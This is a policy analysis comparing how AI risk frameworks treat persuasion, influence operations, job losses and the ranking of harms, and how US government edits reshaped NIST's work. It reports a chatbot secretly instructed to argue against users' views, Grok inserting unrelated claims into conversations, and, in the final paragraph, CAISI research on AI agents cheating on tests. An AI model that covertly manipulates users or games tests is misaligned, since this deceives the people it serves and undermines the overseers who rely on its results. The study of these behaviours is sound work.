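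Among participants who answered again, typically ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

These results weaken the argument that nobody can test for persuasion before release. They also support listing it, since one model can hold far more conversations than a team of canvassers. But they provide little evidence of severity. Giving 14 pence more to a children's charity is not a harm, and Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to have conversations with a median length of 14 minutes.

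### Covert persuasion in everyday use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They recruited registered voters from three US states to use a chatbot they had built with web search and other common features. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group kept the ordinary chatbot. Another got a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The third used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

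Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also translated these effects into votes on a hypothetical proposal for $1,500 a month. The open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. The covert campaign shifted it by 1 point, and the margin of error for that estimate includes zero.

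Part of the explanation is that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had had a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% still never encountered the subject. Those who did changed their views much less than people in the open conversation, perhaps because a passing mention is a weak argument. The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that pushed harder might lose customers.

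In the vaccine example, severity depends on how many people a campaign reaches. A covert campaign that changed the behaviour of 1% of users would need to reach 100 million people to produce a million refusals. Open conversations that changed the behaviour of 21% would need fewer than five million people, but those people would have to agree to talk about vaccines. A real campaign would probably need to reach more people in both cases, because Velez and colleagues chose basic income as a topic on which few Americans have firm views, and telling a survey that you support a payment is easier than refusing a vaccine.

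However, the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could also train a model to be more persuasive, and even a small effect could decide a close election. The experiment is a good reason to keep manipulation on a list of harms, but also to doubt that a high score on a persuasion test means severe harm is near. It partly supports OpenAI's preference for monitoring real use, since a test before release can't show how often a subject will come up.

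Monitoring by the developer is less reassuring if the developer is doing the persuading. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits, which could work because auditors could also see what a chatbot says to persuade people. Neither OpenAI's limits on political customers nor Google DeepMind's category for misuse by threat actors is designed for persuasion by the developer itself.

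### Russian and Iranian campaigns

Government influence campaigns are a more familiar problem. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had closed accounts behind two of them, which its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines".

Dark Clark was a Russian operation in Latin America. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the operators ran a fake research centre and hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt official denials.

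The Iranian operators behind Bogus Bylines invented seven journalists and offered articles about the conflict between the US and Iran to news sites. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators also generated social media comments in bulk, but these got few likes or replies.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated two influence campaigns 4 and 5 on a six-point severity scale, its first high-impact ratings. The scale defines severity differently from the Preparedness Framework, whose threshold neither campaign would come close to meeting. The campaigns would probably also fail the framework's test of being new, because OpenAI said they "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI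 age", with AI making some of the work easier.

The campaigns are strong evidence that the harm exists, which NIST required for its profile, but weak evidence of how much damage it does. Views and official denials show that people saw the material, but they don't show whether it changed anyone's opinions. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) similarly concludes that AI can make foreign influence campaigns bigger and better, but that their effect on public opinion remains uncertain. OpenAI can also report only on operators who used its products.

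The two cases also show a gap in categories based on false content. Much of what the Russian centre published was apparently genuine research by its local staff, and the deception was about who paid for it. A reviewer who checked each article for errors might have approved most of them. The Iranian campaign had been placing articles since July 2025, so monitoring did not stop it quickly either.

### The free-speech objection

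The White House has told NIST to remove the term "misinformation" from the AI RMF. Some people object to any official category for misinformation, arguing that an agency can't measure it without deciding what is true, and that officials are sometimes wrong. In early 2020, for example, US health authorities advised healthy people against wearing masks, then reversed the advice in April. A chatbot that treated the earlier advice as settled would have contradicted people who turned out to be right.

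A government agency can discourage AI models from expressing lawful opinions without banning anything. A company that wants government contracts, or fears a regulator, may train its models to avoid lawful opinions that officials dislike. Users would find it hard to complain because they would never see what was left out.

Defenders of including misinformation usually reply that describing a risk does not regulate speech. NIST can't fine a developer or delete a post, and it doesn't judge any particular claim in its entry on information integrity.

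This reply is convincing only for the parts of a framework that describe risks. NIST also suggests actions for each risk, and other authorities can write a voluntary list into contracts or laws. The reply is even weaker for the EU code, because a signatory must reduce the risk of manipulation to an acceptable level before it goes ahead with a model.

The objection hardly applies to confabulation, since a company that corrects its chatbot for giving the wrong poll closing time is not censoring anyone. It applies most strongly to persuasion, even though the dispute has been about the word "misinformation". Changing people's minds with true claims is what free speech is meant to protect, and a category that treated every large shift in opinion as harmful would include good teaching. Google DeepMind and OpenAI try to avoid this with the words "harmful" and "distortion", but political opponents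 will disagree about what those words cover.

Drafters could avoid much of the problem by defining the harm as deception about who is speaking or why. Presenting the seven fictitious Iranian journalists as real is deceptive whatever one thinks of their articles, and so is a secret instruction to argue against users' views, even if every argument is sound. An auditor could look for either kind of deception without deciding who is right about Iran or basic income.

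## Effects on jobs, markets and the environment

The frameworks differ widely in how they treat job losses, such as when an accurate AI system replaces call centre staff. They also differ on energy use, copyright infringement and market concentration (control of a market by a few companies), which, like job losses, build up across a whole economy.

| Document | Jobs | Environment | Copyright | Market concentration |
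|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's generative AI profile | No entry | Own entry | Own entry, as intellectual property | No entry |
| International AI Safety Report 2025 | Section | Section | Section | Section |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Section | No section | No section | No section |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta frameworks | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
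| EU code | Not compulsory, but could count as a risk to society as a whole | Example of a risk to consider | Own chapter | Example of a risk to consider, as concentration of power |

NIST's profile mentions labour markets only as an example of where AI's effects can reach beyond any one system or organisation, alongside "access to opportunity" and "the creative economies". The older AI RMF is slightly more helpful, because its chart of harms by victim includes damage to a person's economic opportunity.

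The four developers in the table study employment outside their frameworks, if at all. Anthropic's Economic Index tracks the kinds of work people use Claude for, and OpenAI's GDPval tests models on tasks from 44 occupations. Neither project has a threshold at which the company would hold back a model. Some developer frameworks cover the automation of AI research because it could speed up AI development dangerously, not because researchers might lose their jobs.

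### Why the entry tests leave jobs out

Drafters could defend leaving job losses out of a risk framework on the grounds that no single system causes them, no single developer can prevent them, and new jobs elsewhere may make up for them.

A risk framework can include job losses even though they rarely have a single cause. If 10,000 employers each advertise one fewer trainee post, nobody can say which AI model was responsible. Carbon emissions also come from many systems at once, yet NIST lists environmental impacts. A developer can estimate its own share of emissions, although NIST concedes that there is no agreed method for doing so, and an employer can count the posts it has cut just as easily.

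An employer turned away by one developer could buy a similar system from another, but attackers can also switch to a cheap open model, and developers still track cyberattacks. The more important difference is that a developer can refuse to help with an attack and still sell its product, whereas doing people's work cheaply is a large part of what it sells.

Bengio and colleagues say developers could release systems more slowly, so that workers have time to adapt, or favour systems that create new tasks for people. But it is often hard to predict whether a system will replace workers or help them, so a capability threshold for job losses would be difficult to write. Bengio and colleagues also point out that companies have less reason to invest in preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The features that keep job losses off developers' lists therefore also make developers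 unlikely to deal with them voluntarily.

The possibility of gains elsewhere is the best of the three arguments. Suppose 100 call centre agents handle 5,000 calls a day, and an AI assistant raises each agent's output by 25%, which is within the usual range in workplace experiments. The company then needs only 80 agents to handle the same calls. If better service attracts enough customers to bring in 6,250 calls a day, it needs all 100 again. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), describes both possibilities. The Treasury considers the net effect uncertain because firms have not used AI for long enough, or widely enough, for studies to settle the question.

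A net gain in jobs does little for the 20 agents who lost theirs, unless they get the new ones. By the no-AI baseline that NIST uses for bias, the company has harmed them even if the economy gains 30 jobs elsewhere. OpenAI's financial threshold instead measures "economic damage" to the economy as a whole. The agents' lost pay becomes profit for the company or lower prices for its customers, so millions of people could lose their jobs without much damage by that measure.

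NIST gave a different reason, the shortage of studies on generative AI. Its footnote cites industry surveys showing that employers and employees were thinking about the disruption, but some better evidence existed by then. Research that was already circulating in 2023, and that Bengio and colleagues cite, found that within four months of ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%.

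The evidence NIST accepted on the environment was hardly stronger. NIST quotes an estimate that training one large language model can emit as much carbon as 300 round-trip flights between New York and San Francisco. The estimate seems to come from a 2019 paper by Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, who got a figure of that size for an automated search through many model designs, and a far lower one for training a single model. Their flight comparison also used one passenger's share of the emissions, not the whole plane's.

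### The 2025 and 2026 editions of the safety report

The 2026 International AI Safety Report renamed its section on labour market "risks" to "impacts", which suits a subject where the same system can help one worker and displace another. The report cites an estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones involve tasks that general-purpose AI could affect. The estimate measures exposure to AI, not expected job losses.

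In 2026, Bengio and colleagues added mostly measurements. Two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, found no relationship between AI and total employment. Other research found fewer young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while the number of older workers there held steady or rose. In Britain, firms highly exposed to AI slowed hiring, particularly for junior posts. The share of US workers using AI rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by mid-2025.

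The 2026 edition also explains why the effects vary between jobs. If AI takes over the expert parts of a job, more people can do what remains, so employment tends to rise and wages to fall. If it takes over the simple parts, the job becomes more skilled, and wages tend to rise while employment falls. For example, if AI checks the invoices that trainee accountants used to learn from, a firm may only want people who can already do the rest of the job.

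Economists disagree about future job losses partly because they make different assumptions about whether AI will ever do nearly all tasks more cost-effectively than people, and another year of employment data can't show which assumption is right.

### Young workers in three countries

The best-known evidence on young workers is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study of payroll records covering millions of US workers. The August revision, which the researchers summarise in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, extends the records to June 2026. Since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it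 had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower a year earlier.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job losses. The change comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more people leaving or losing jobs. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms or account for rising interest rates and remote work, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the paper, accepted that young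 people in these occupations were struggling but called the diagnosis flawed.

In *Generative AI*, a study the Banque de France published on 8 October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work than in other occupations. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

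Total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms, and contract terminations were also falling, which makes the French result harder to interpret. If a firm of 100 people loses 12 a year instead of 20, it can stay the same size with eight fewer openings, and young people looking for a first job will probably notice most. People might be staying in their jobs because of AI or because of a weak economy. Genre and Parpais describe a survey of about 7,000 French companies, which expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

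The evidence of harm is weaker in Canada. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame for falling youth hiring, as reported in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), whereas in the US young people's employment grew in the less exposed occupations. An earlier Statistics Canada study by Mehdi and Frenette found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI, though growth was weaker for younger workers.

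The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people were having more trouble getting work in occupations highly exposed to AI than in others. Workers in the two groups lost or left jobs at similar rates. But the bank measured the change in job-finding from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so AI can't explain all of it.

These studies are good evidence that young people in occupations exposed to AI are doing worse in at least some countries, but weaker evidence that AI is responsible. The evidence should still meet NIST's evidence condition, as the studies on biological weapons did. A revised profile could list labour effects without claiming that AI has reduced total employment.

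This harm is easy to miss because hiring plays such a large part in it. An auditor could examine the 60 applications that the biased hiring tool rejected, but if an employer never advertises a post, there are no applications to examine and nobody knows that they would have got the job. Incident reports will therefore contain very little about labour effects, while payroll records can at least be used to estimate how many young people are missing from payrolls.

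### Energy, copyright and market concentration

It is easier to hold a company responsible for environmental harm than for a job opening that never appears. NIST's entry notes that generating text takes more energy than sorting it into categories, and that smaller versions of a model can take less energy to run. A developer can act on both points. The EU AI Act also requires most providers of general-purpose models to document the models' energy consumption. The 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, mentions energy as a constraint that could slow AI progress.

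Copyright differs from the other harms here because somebody owns the work and can sue. NIST's entry covers models that reproduce protected material from their training data. NIST also notes that lawyers were still debating how copyright applies to output that resembles a work without strictly copying it. The entry covers an illustrator whose picture a model reproduces, but NIST has no entry for labour effects, such as an illustrator losing commissions to AI images that copy nobody in particular. Data may not show how common such losses are. Mehdi, Lesica and colleagues (2026) studied AI exposure in Canada's cultural industries and could not separate AI's effects from older trends and other economic pressures.

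The safety report now treats market concentration as a background condition. Bengio and colleagues discuss it in their chapter on risk management, where they warn that a fault in one widely used model can affect health care, finance and education at the same time. Buying from several vendors may not help much, because separately developed models can share weaknesses. The cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, which makes it hard for new competitors to enter. But the chapter focuses on technical failure and outside scrutiny. A business that depends on one of three suppliers may also pay too much, and the report no longer has a section on that harm.

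### Who spoke for workers

Interest groups addressed several of these subjects in their comments on NIST's draft profile. The American Association of Independent Music, the National Music Publishers' Association and the Recording Industry Association of America filed a joint submission. Public Knowledge asked for less emphasis on copyright, and SIIA wanted NIST to deal with the environment elsewhere.

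None of the 82 entries on NIST's list is a trade union, but one is Magnit, a company that manages contract workers for employers. The consultation was public, so unions could have commented. They also had some access to NIST through the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, which was founded by the largest US union federation and joined the consortium that NIST set up in 2024 to work on AI safety.

The 2026 safety report lists 30 civil society organisations as reviewers. None is a union, and one is NASSCOM, which represents India's technology companies. Workers' interests did get attention from two economists: Daron Acemoglu, who has written extensively about automation, was a senior adviser, and David Autor, who studies labour, reviewed the report informally. Economists are well placed to judge studies of payroll data, but those data show only whether someone such as a call centre agent still has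 a job. A union would be more likely to know if the agent now spends the day handling complaints about a chatbot's mistakes.

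## What order, length and number of actions show about emphasis

NIST's generative AI profile lists its twelve risks alphabetically, so their order doesn't show which ones concern NIST most. The category on CBRN weapons comes first and the one on bias comes sixth, but the weapons category would have come last if NIST had named it "Weapons".

The April 2024 draft was also alphabetical and began with CBRN, which AgencyIQ's *What life sciences companies need to know about NIST’s new AI guidance* calls "number one". Bias was then part of "Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization", which is second to last in the list in BABL AI's *NIST Releases Groundbreaking Framework for Managing Risks in Generative AI*. Renaming the category "Harmful Bias or Homogenization" moved it from eleventh place to sixth. NIST removed hateful content from the category at the same time, so the higher position doesn't show that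 the subject had become more important.

Readers of a risk list don't always follow its order. Hogan Lovells' *Mitigating Generative AI Risks* uses the draft's first, eighth and eleventh risks as examples.

A risk's position in a framework matters more when it has practical consequences. Companies that sign the EU code must assess the four compulsory risks but can decide for themselves whether discrimination needs a full assessment. OpenAI can hold up a release over risks in its tracked categories but not over those in its research categories. In both cases, the consequences depend on the risk's tier, not its order within the tier.

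The International AI Safety Report tends to list the worst harms late. Under malicious use, both full editions start with fake content and end with biological and chemical weapons. Under malfunctions, they start with unreliable products and end with loss of control.

NIST leaves ranking to the organisations that use its profile. Its suggested actions include keeping an up-to-date hierarchy of risks and ranking harms such as deepfakes and disinformation by likelihood and impact. A bank could therefore follow the profile closely and put bias at the top of its own list.

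### Counting NIST's suggested actions

The number of actions NIST suggests for each risk might be a better guide to its priorities. The final profile has 212 actions, about half as many as the draft, and NIST tags each one with the risks it addresses. The table counts an action once for each of its tags, for a total of 430. The last column counts only the 87 actions with a single tag.

| Risk | Actions with this tag | Actions with only this tag |
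|---|---|---|
| Information integrity | 73 | 24 |
| Human-AI configuration | 58 | 17 |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | 57 | 13 |
| Information security | 51 | 11 |
| Value chain and component integration | 36 | 10 |
| CBRN information or capabilities | 31 | 0 |
| Dangerous, violent, or hateful content | 31 | 2 |
| Data privacy | 29 | 2 |
| Intellectual property | 28 | 1 |
| Confabulation | 18 | 4 |
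| Obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content | 14 | 0 |
| Environmental impacts | 4 | 3 |

The count treats small variations in a risk's name as the same tag. It leaves out "Civil Rights violations", which NIST uses once as a tag but doesn't include among the twelve risks.

CBRN weapons tie for sixth, and no action is about them alone. NIST usually pairs them with other dangers that a developer would look for in the same tests, such as help with cyberattacks. The top five risks are the same in both columns, so their place in the top five doesn't depend on actions with many tags.

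Information integrity comes first in number of actions, probably because of how NIST wrote the profile. NIST drew on a public working group that dealt with only four themes: governance, testing before deployment, disclosure of incidents, and content provenance (records of where content came from and how people have changed it). NIST says the actions mainly address these themes. About half of the 73 actions on information integrity mention provenance, so the total reflects what the group discussed more than how much NIST feared misinformation.

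A risk can also have few actions because nobody knows what to do about it. With no agreed way to measure environmental impacts, three of the four environmental actions are about documenting or estimating them and checking carbon offsets. The fourth is about identifying who or what a system might affect. NIST describes confabulation as a natural result of how generative models work, which may be why it has only 18 actions.

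Each action counts as one, but the actions vary greatly in size. One is a full fairness assessment, with field tests, several statistical measures and manual checks of outputs. Another is writing down the instructions a company gives to the people who label its data. The tags can also be too narrow. An action on documenting any risk that a company can't measure is tagged only for information integrity, though it applies to all twelve risks.

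The count also doesn't show whether the actions are good. Bias has the third-highest count, but Serena Oduro complained that NIST had made its actions less specific.

### Page lengths in the safety report

The International AI Safety Report gave malicious use 26 pages in both January 2025 and 2026 (Bengio, 2025; Bengio et al., 2026). Over the same period, the pages on malfunctions fell from 22 to 13 and those on systemic risks from 39 to 12. These counts are based on the starting pages in the tables of contents. Malicious use therefore rose from 30% of the pages on individual risks to 51%.

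Most of this change comes from dropping six sections. Of the remaining sections, labour shrank the most, from nine pages to five, even though researchers had published a good deal of new employment data. Loss of control shrank from ten pages to eight but became the longest section on any risk.

The section on the environment was the longest of the thirteen in 2025, at 11 pages, but it was gone a year later, which suggests that length is not a reliable sign of priority. Its length may have had more to do with the amount of available research, or with who was writing. Emma Strubell, who is well known for her work on the energy used to train language models, was in the 2025 writing group but not the 2026 one.

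### What 65 frameworks cover

A broader way to look for emphasis is to count how many frameworks mention each harm. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) did this in *The AI Risk Repository*, using a database they built at MIT. They searched academic databases for documents that classify AI risks, asked the documents' authors for more, and followed citations. They then copied each risk into their own database with a quotation and page number.

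The AI Risk Repository started with the existing classification that fitted best and revised it until every risk had a place. It coded each risk as the original document presented it, without adding interpretation. The final classification has seven domains divided into 24 subdomains. By March 2025 the database held 1,612 risks from 65 documents.

| Domain | Documents that cover it | Share of all risks |
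|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 76% | 19% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 75% | 26% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 71% | 16% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 70% | 15% |
| Privacy and security | 68% | 12% |
| Human-computer interaction | 49% | 7% |
| Misinformation | 46% | 4% |

The first five domains are close together. Misinformation comes last partly because Slattery and colleagues put deliberate disinformation in a subdomain of malicious actors. That subdomain also includes surveillance, and 51% of the documents cover it. NIST groups deliberate and accidental falsehoods under information integrity, so misinformation looks much more prominent in its profile.

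Harms can also rank differently in the two columns. Unfair discrimination appears in 63% of documents and toxic content in 33%, but toxic content accounts for more of the individual risks (8% against 6%). Documents that cover toxic content seem to divide it more finely, with separate entries for hate speech, violence and so on, which increases its share of the risks counted.

The documents covered an average of eight of the 24 subdomains, and none covered more than 19. Leaving out labour or loss of control is therefore quite normal, and each omission is weak evidence of what a framework's drafters thought.

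The choice of documents also affects the results. When the database covered 43 documents, AI systems caused 51% of the risks and people caused 34%, according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. With 65 documents, the figures were 41% and 39%. Version 4, announced in December 2025, added nine more frameworks and brought the total to over 1,700 risks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

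The percentages combine academic, company and government documents, so they can't show whether companies and governments emphasise different harms. A separate project by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains the database, sorts laws and other governance documents by the same kinds of risk. Comparing its results with a similar classification of developer frameworks would test this much better than counting pages.

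### Whether to rank harms at all

Some people want drafters to rank harms openly, with the gravest first, mainly because money and staff are limited, as Johns Hopkins pointed out when it asked NIST to split up the CBRN category. An unranked list also leaves the choice of priorities to companies. A company that can afford to test for only four of NIST's twelve risks may pick the four that are cheapest to test.

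Opponents of ranking worry about the harms that end up at the bottom. CDT warned that ranking by the number of people affected puts harms to small groups there. Ranking by the worst possible outcome also puts harms that are already happening near the bottom, because a biased hiring tool will never look as bad as a pandemic. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* complains that debate is fixated on "science-fiction scenarios" while slower, structural harms build up.

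However, that article was reporting on a ranking. In June 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* presented the views of 272 experts on the database's 24 subdomains. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' responses. For each risk, they estimated the likelihood of five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, by 2030.

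In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information if organisations carry on as they are. When they assumed that governments and companies would take sensible, cost-effective precautions, they still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe. These five included environmental harm and the combined category of inequality and unemployment, but not competition or false information.

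Someone worried about weapons can therefore cite either of the study's lists, and someone worried about jobs can cite the second. The study also shows that how often documents mention a harm has little to do with how severe experts expect it to be. Competition was among the experts' top five, but only 21% of the documents in the database mention it, and NIST's profile has no entry for it.

The probabilities call for caution. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. If those risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. The answers probably imply a lower figure, because one event can involve several risks, as when a cyberattack also spreads false information. The definition of catastrophe is also fairly broad, since it includes $100 billion in damage, half of OpenAI's minimum.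 The published figures are averages, which a few very worried experts can pull up. If nine experts say 1% and one says 91%, the average is 10%.

### Multiplying likelihood by severity

The usual way to rank risks is to multiply how likely a harm is by how bad it would be. Suppose that mistakes by medical chatbots kill 200 people a year, and that a pandemic engineered with AI help would kill 10 million. The pandemic ranks first if its chance is 1 in 10,000 a year, which gives 1,000 expected deaths a year, but it ranks below the chatbots if its chance is 1 in a million, which gives 10.

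Nobody knows which figure is closer, and there are no past cases to count. But multiplying shows that the order changes at a probability of 1 in 50,000. If every serious estimate is above that, the pandemic ranks first, even if experts disagree by a factor of a hundred. If the estimates fall on both sides, the calculation can't settle the order, and anyone who publishes a single ranking has in effect chosen a probability.

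Ranking the harms also doesn't settle where to spend money. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the pandemic causes five times as many expected deaths as the chatbots. Suppose a developer can afford either a safeguard that cuts the chance of a pandemic by 5% or a medical check that halves the chatbot deaths. The safeguard saves an expected 50 lives a year and the check saves 100, so the developer should start with the lower-ranked harm.

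Some harms, such as lost job interviews and deaths, have no agreed common unit. The MIT study dealt with this by using one five-point scale for ten kinds of harm, including harms to privacy and democratic norms, so the collapse of privacy and a million deaths could both count as catastrophic. People who object to that comparison will also object to any ranking based on it.

Drafters can make such disagreements easier to see by keeping the parts of a ranking separate. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* partly does this by assessing the evidence for each risk separately from its severity. If a reader thinks biological attacks are far less likely than the drafters do, they can then change that judgement and keep the rest.

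## Government instructions to remove or rename harms

Drafters usually decide how a framework orders and words its harms, but governments can overrule them. Since 2025, the White House has told NIST to remove three subjects from the AI RMF, and the American and British governments have each taken the word "safety" out of the name of an AI institute. In September 2026, President Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence". Only some of these changes go beyond wording and affect which harms anyone tests for.

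### One line in the AI Action Plan

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, recommends that NIST revise the AI RMF "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The recommendation appears in a part of the plan about free speech and American values. Concern with free speech explains the removal of misinformation much better than the removal of climate change, and the plan gives no separate reason for each item.

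The plan recommends more than 90 actions, over 25 of which name NIST, according to slides NIST (2026) prepared for an advisory committee. It is neither a law nor an executive order. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing that January, describes the plan as encouraging the revision, but NIST writes that the plan "tasked" it with making the change. The difference probably matters little in practice, because NIST is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary answers to the president.

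### Where the words occur

Taken literally, the instruction affects very little of the AI RMF. The terms "misinformation" and "climate change" do not seem to appear in version 1.0. The generative AI profile addresses both subjects much more clearly.

| Subject | AI RMF 1.0 | Generative AI profile |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | The word is apparently absent | Part of the entry on information integrity |
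| Diversity, equity and inclusion | The full phrase occurs at least twice: in Govern 3, on staffing, and in an appendix on the experts who could help design a system | No entry of that name, but the entry on harmful bias covers unequal treatment |
| Climate change | The phrase is apparently absent, but harm includes damage to the environment and the planet, and Measure 2.12 is about assessing environmental impact | The entry on environmental impacts covers carbon emissions |

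Related wording is more common than the three listed terms. In the framework's executive summary, NIST uses none of those terms but mentions the natural environment three times, sustainability twice and inequitable outcomes twice. It also says that responsible AI should produce "equitable" technology.

Diversity, equity and inclusion is the only one of the three that clearly appears in the framework, where it is a workforce practice rather than a harm. Govern 3 recommends that organisations prioritise a diverse and inclusive workforce when they assess and manage AI risks, and one of its subcategories recommends a team with a range of backgrounds and expertise. If NIST deleted only Govern 3, an employer following the framework would still check whether its hiring tool was fair to women. But a team with similar backgrounds may be less likely to ask whether a blind applicant can open the hiring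 test.

Under a broader reading of the instruction, NIST could remove much more. It could drop fairness from its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI if it decided that fairness was a form of equity, and environmental damage from its definition of harm if it decided that energy use was a climate subject.

The plan's drafters may have been thinking of the profile, since their list fits it better than it fits the document they named. Editing the profile would take more work. NIST could easily replace the word "misinformation" with "false content", but removing the subject would mean rewriting or deleting the risk with the most suggested actions.

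### The revision as of December 2026

NIST had not published a revised AI RMF by early December 2026. In its March slides, NIST listed the revision as future work. In June, its main page on the framework had a notice that version 1.0 "is being revised", and its AI resource site had a similar notice in August. Neither page offered a draft or a call for comments.

The notices mention only AI RMF 1.0. NIST still offers the July 2024 profile on the same page with no warning that it might change, so the profile does not seem to be part of the revision. It could still change, because President Biden's order, which called for the profile, is no longer in force, and in January 2025 President Trump told agencies to review what they had done under it.

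The White House received more than 10,000 public comments before the Action Plan came out, according to the House Science Committee. Commenters were suggesting what the plan should contain and could not respond to this instruction, because they had not seen the plan. NIST does not appear to have asked anyone outside government to comment on revised wording.

The edits could have legal effects even though NIST's documents are voluntary. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 lets a company cite its compliance with the latest version of the generative AI profile, or a similar framework, as part of its defence against some claims. If NIST removed a risk from the profile, a company in Texas could pay less attention to that risk without weakening its defence.

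### Institutes that lost the word "safety"

| Date | Change of words | Change in what is tested |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | The UK's AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute | Bias leaves the institute's focus; work on weapons and cyberattacks continues |
| June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Work on weapons and cyberattacks continues; Chinese models get more attention |
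| July 2025 | The White House tells NIST to remove three subjects from the AI RMF | None so far |
| 2026 | NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium becomes the AI Consortium | New groups form to work on measurement; fairness had already lost its place in 2025 |
| September 2026 | "AI" becomes "SI" in federal documents | None required |

When the British government announced its change on 14 February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary at the time, also said the institute's work "won't change".

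Those two statements aren't fully consistent. In early 2024, the institute published an exercise in which a language model gave a teenager different career advice depending on whether the parents were affluent. A test like that now falls outside its focus, though bias seems to have been a small part of its work. Excluding free speech has had less effect than it might suggest, because the institute still studies political persuasion. Its researchers took part in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, in which AI beat champion debaters.

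US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it six tasks, which the House Science Committee lists. One is to run unclassified tests for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks. The institute had already tested whether models from Anthropic and OpenAI could help with biology and cyberattacks in late 2024, so this part of its mission is mostly unchanged. CAISI's other tasks include being the AI industry's main contact in government, leading evaluations of foreign systems and ensuring that the United States dominates international AI standards.

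Despite the instruction about misinformation, the government still tests foreign models for it. In the same plan, the White House told NIST to test Chinese models for agreement with "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", and CAISI has since reported on how models from the Chinese company DeepSeek advance the party's narratives. Testing whether a chatbot repeats misleading propaganda is a test for misinformation, though the government has changed whose falsehoods it looks for. The plan also suggested turning a NIST programme that evaluates deepfake detection into a formal guideline.

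The March slides also show that CAISI is studying how AI agents cheat on tests. Such cheating is a form of misalignment, a safety problem that NIST left off its list in 2024, when CAISI was still an institute with "safety" in its name.

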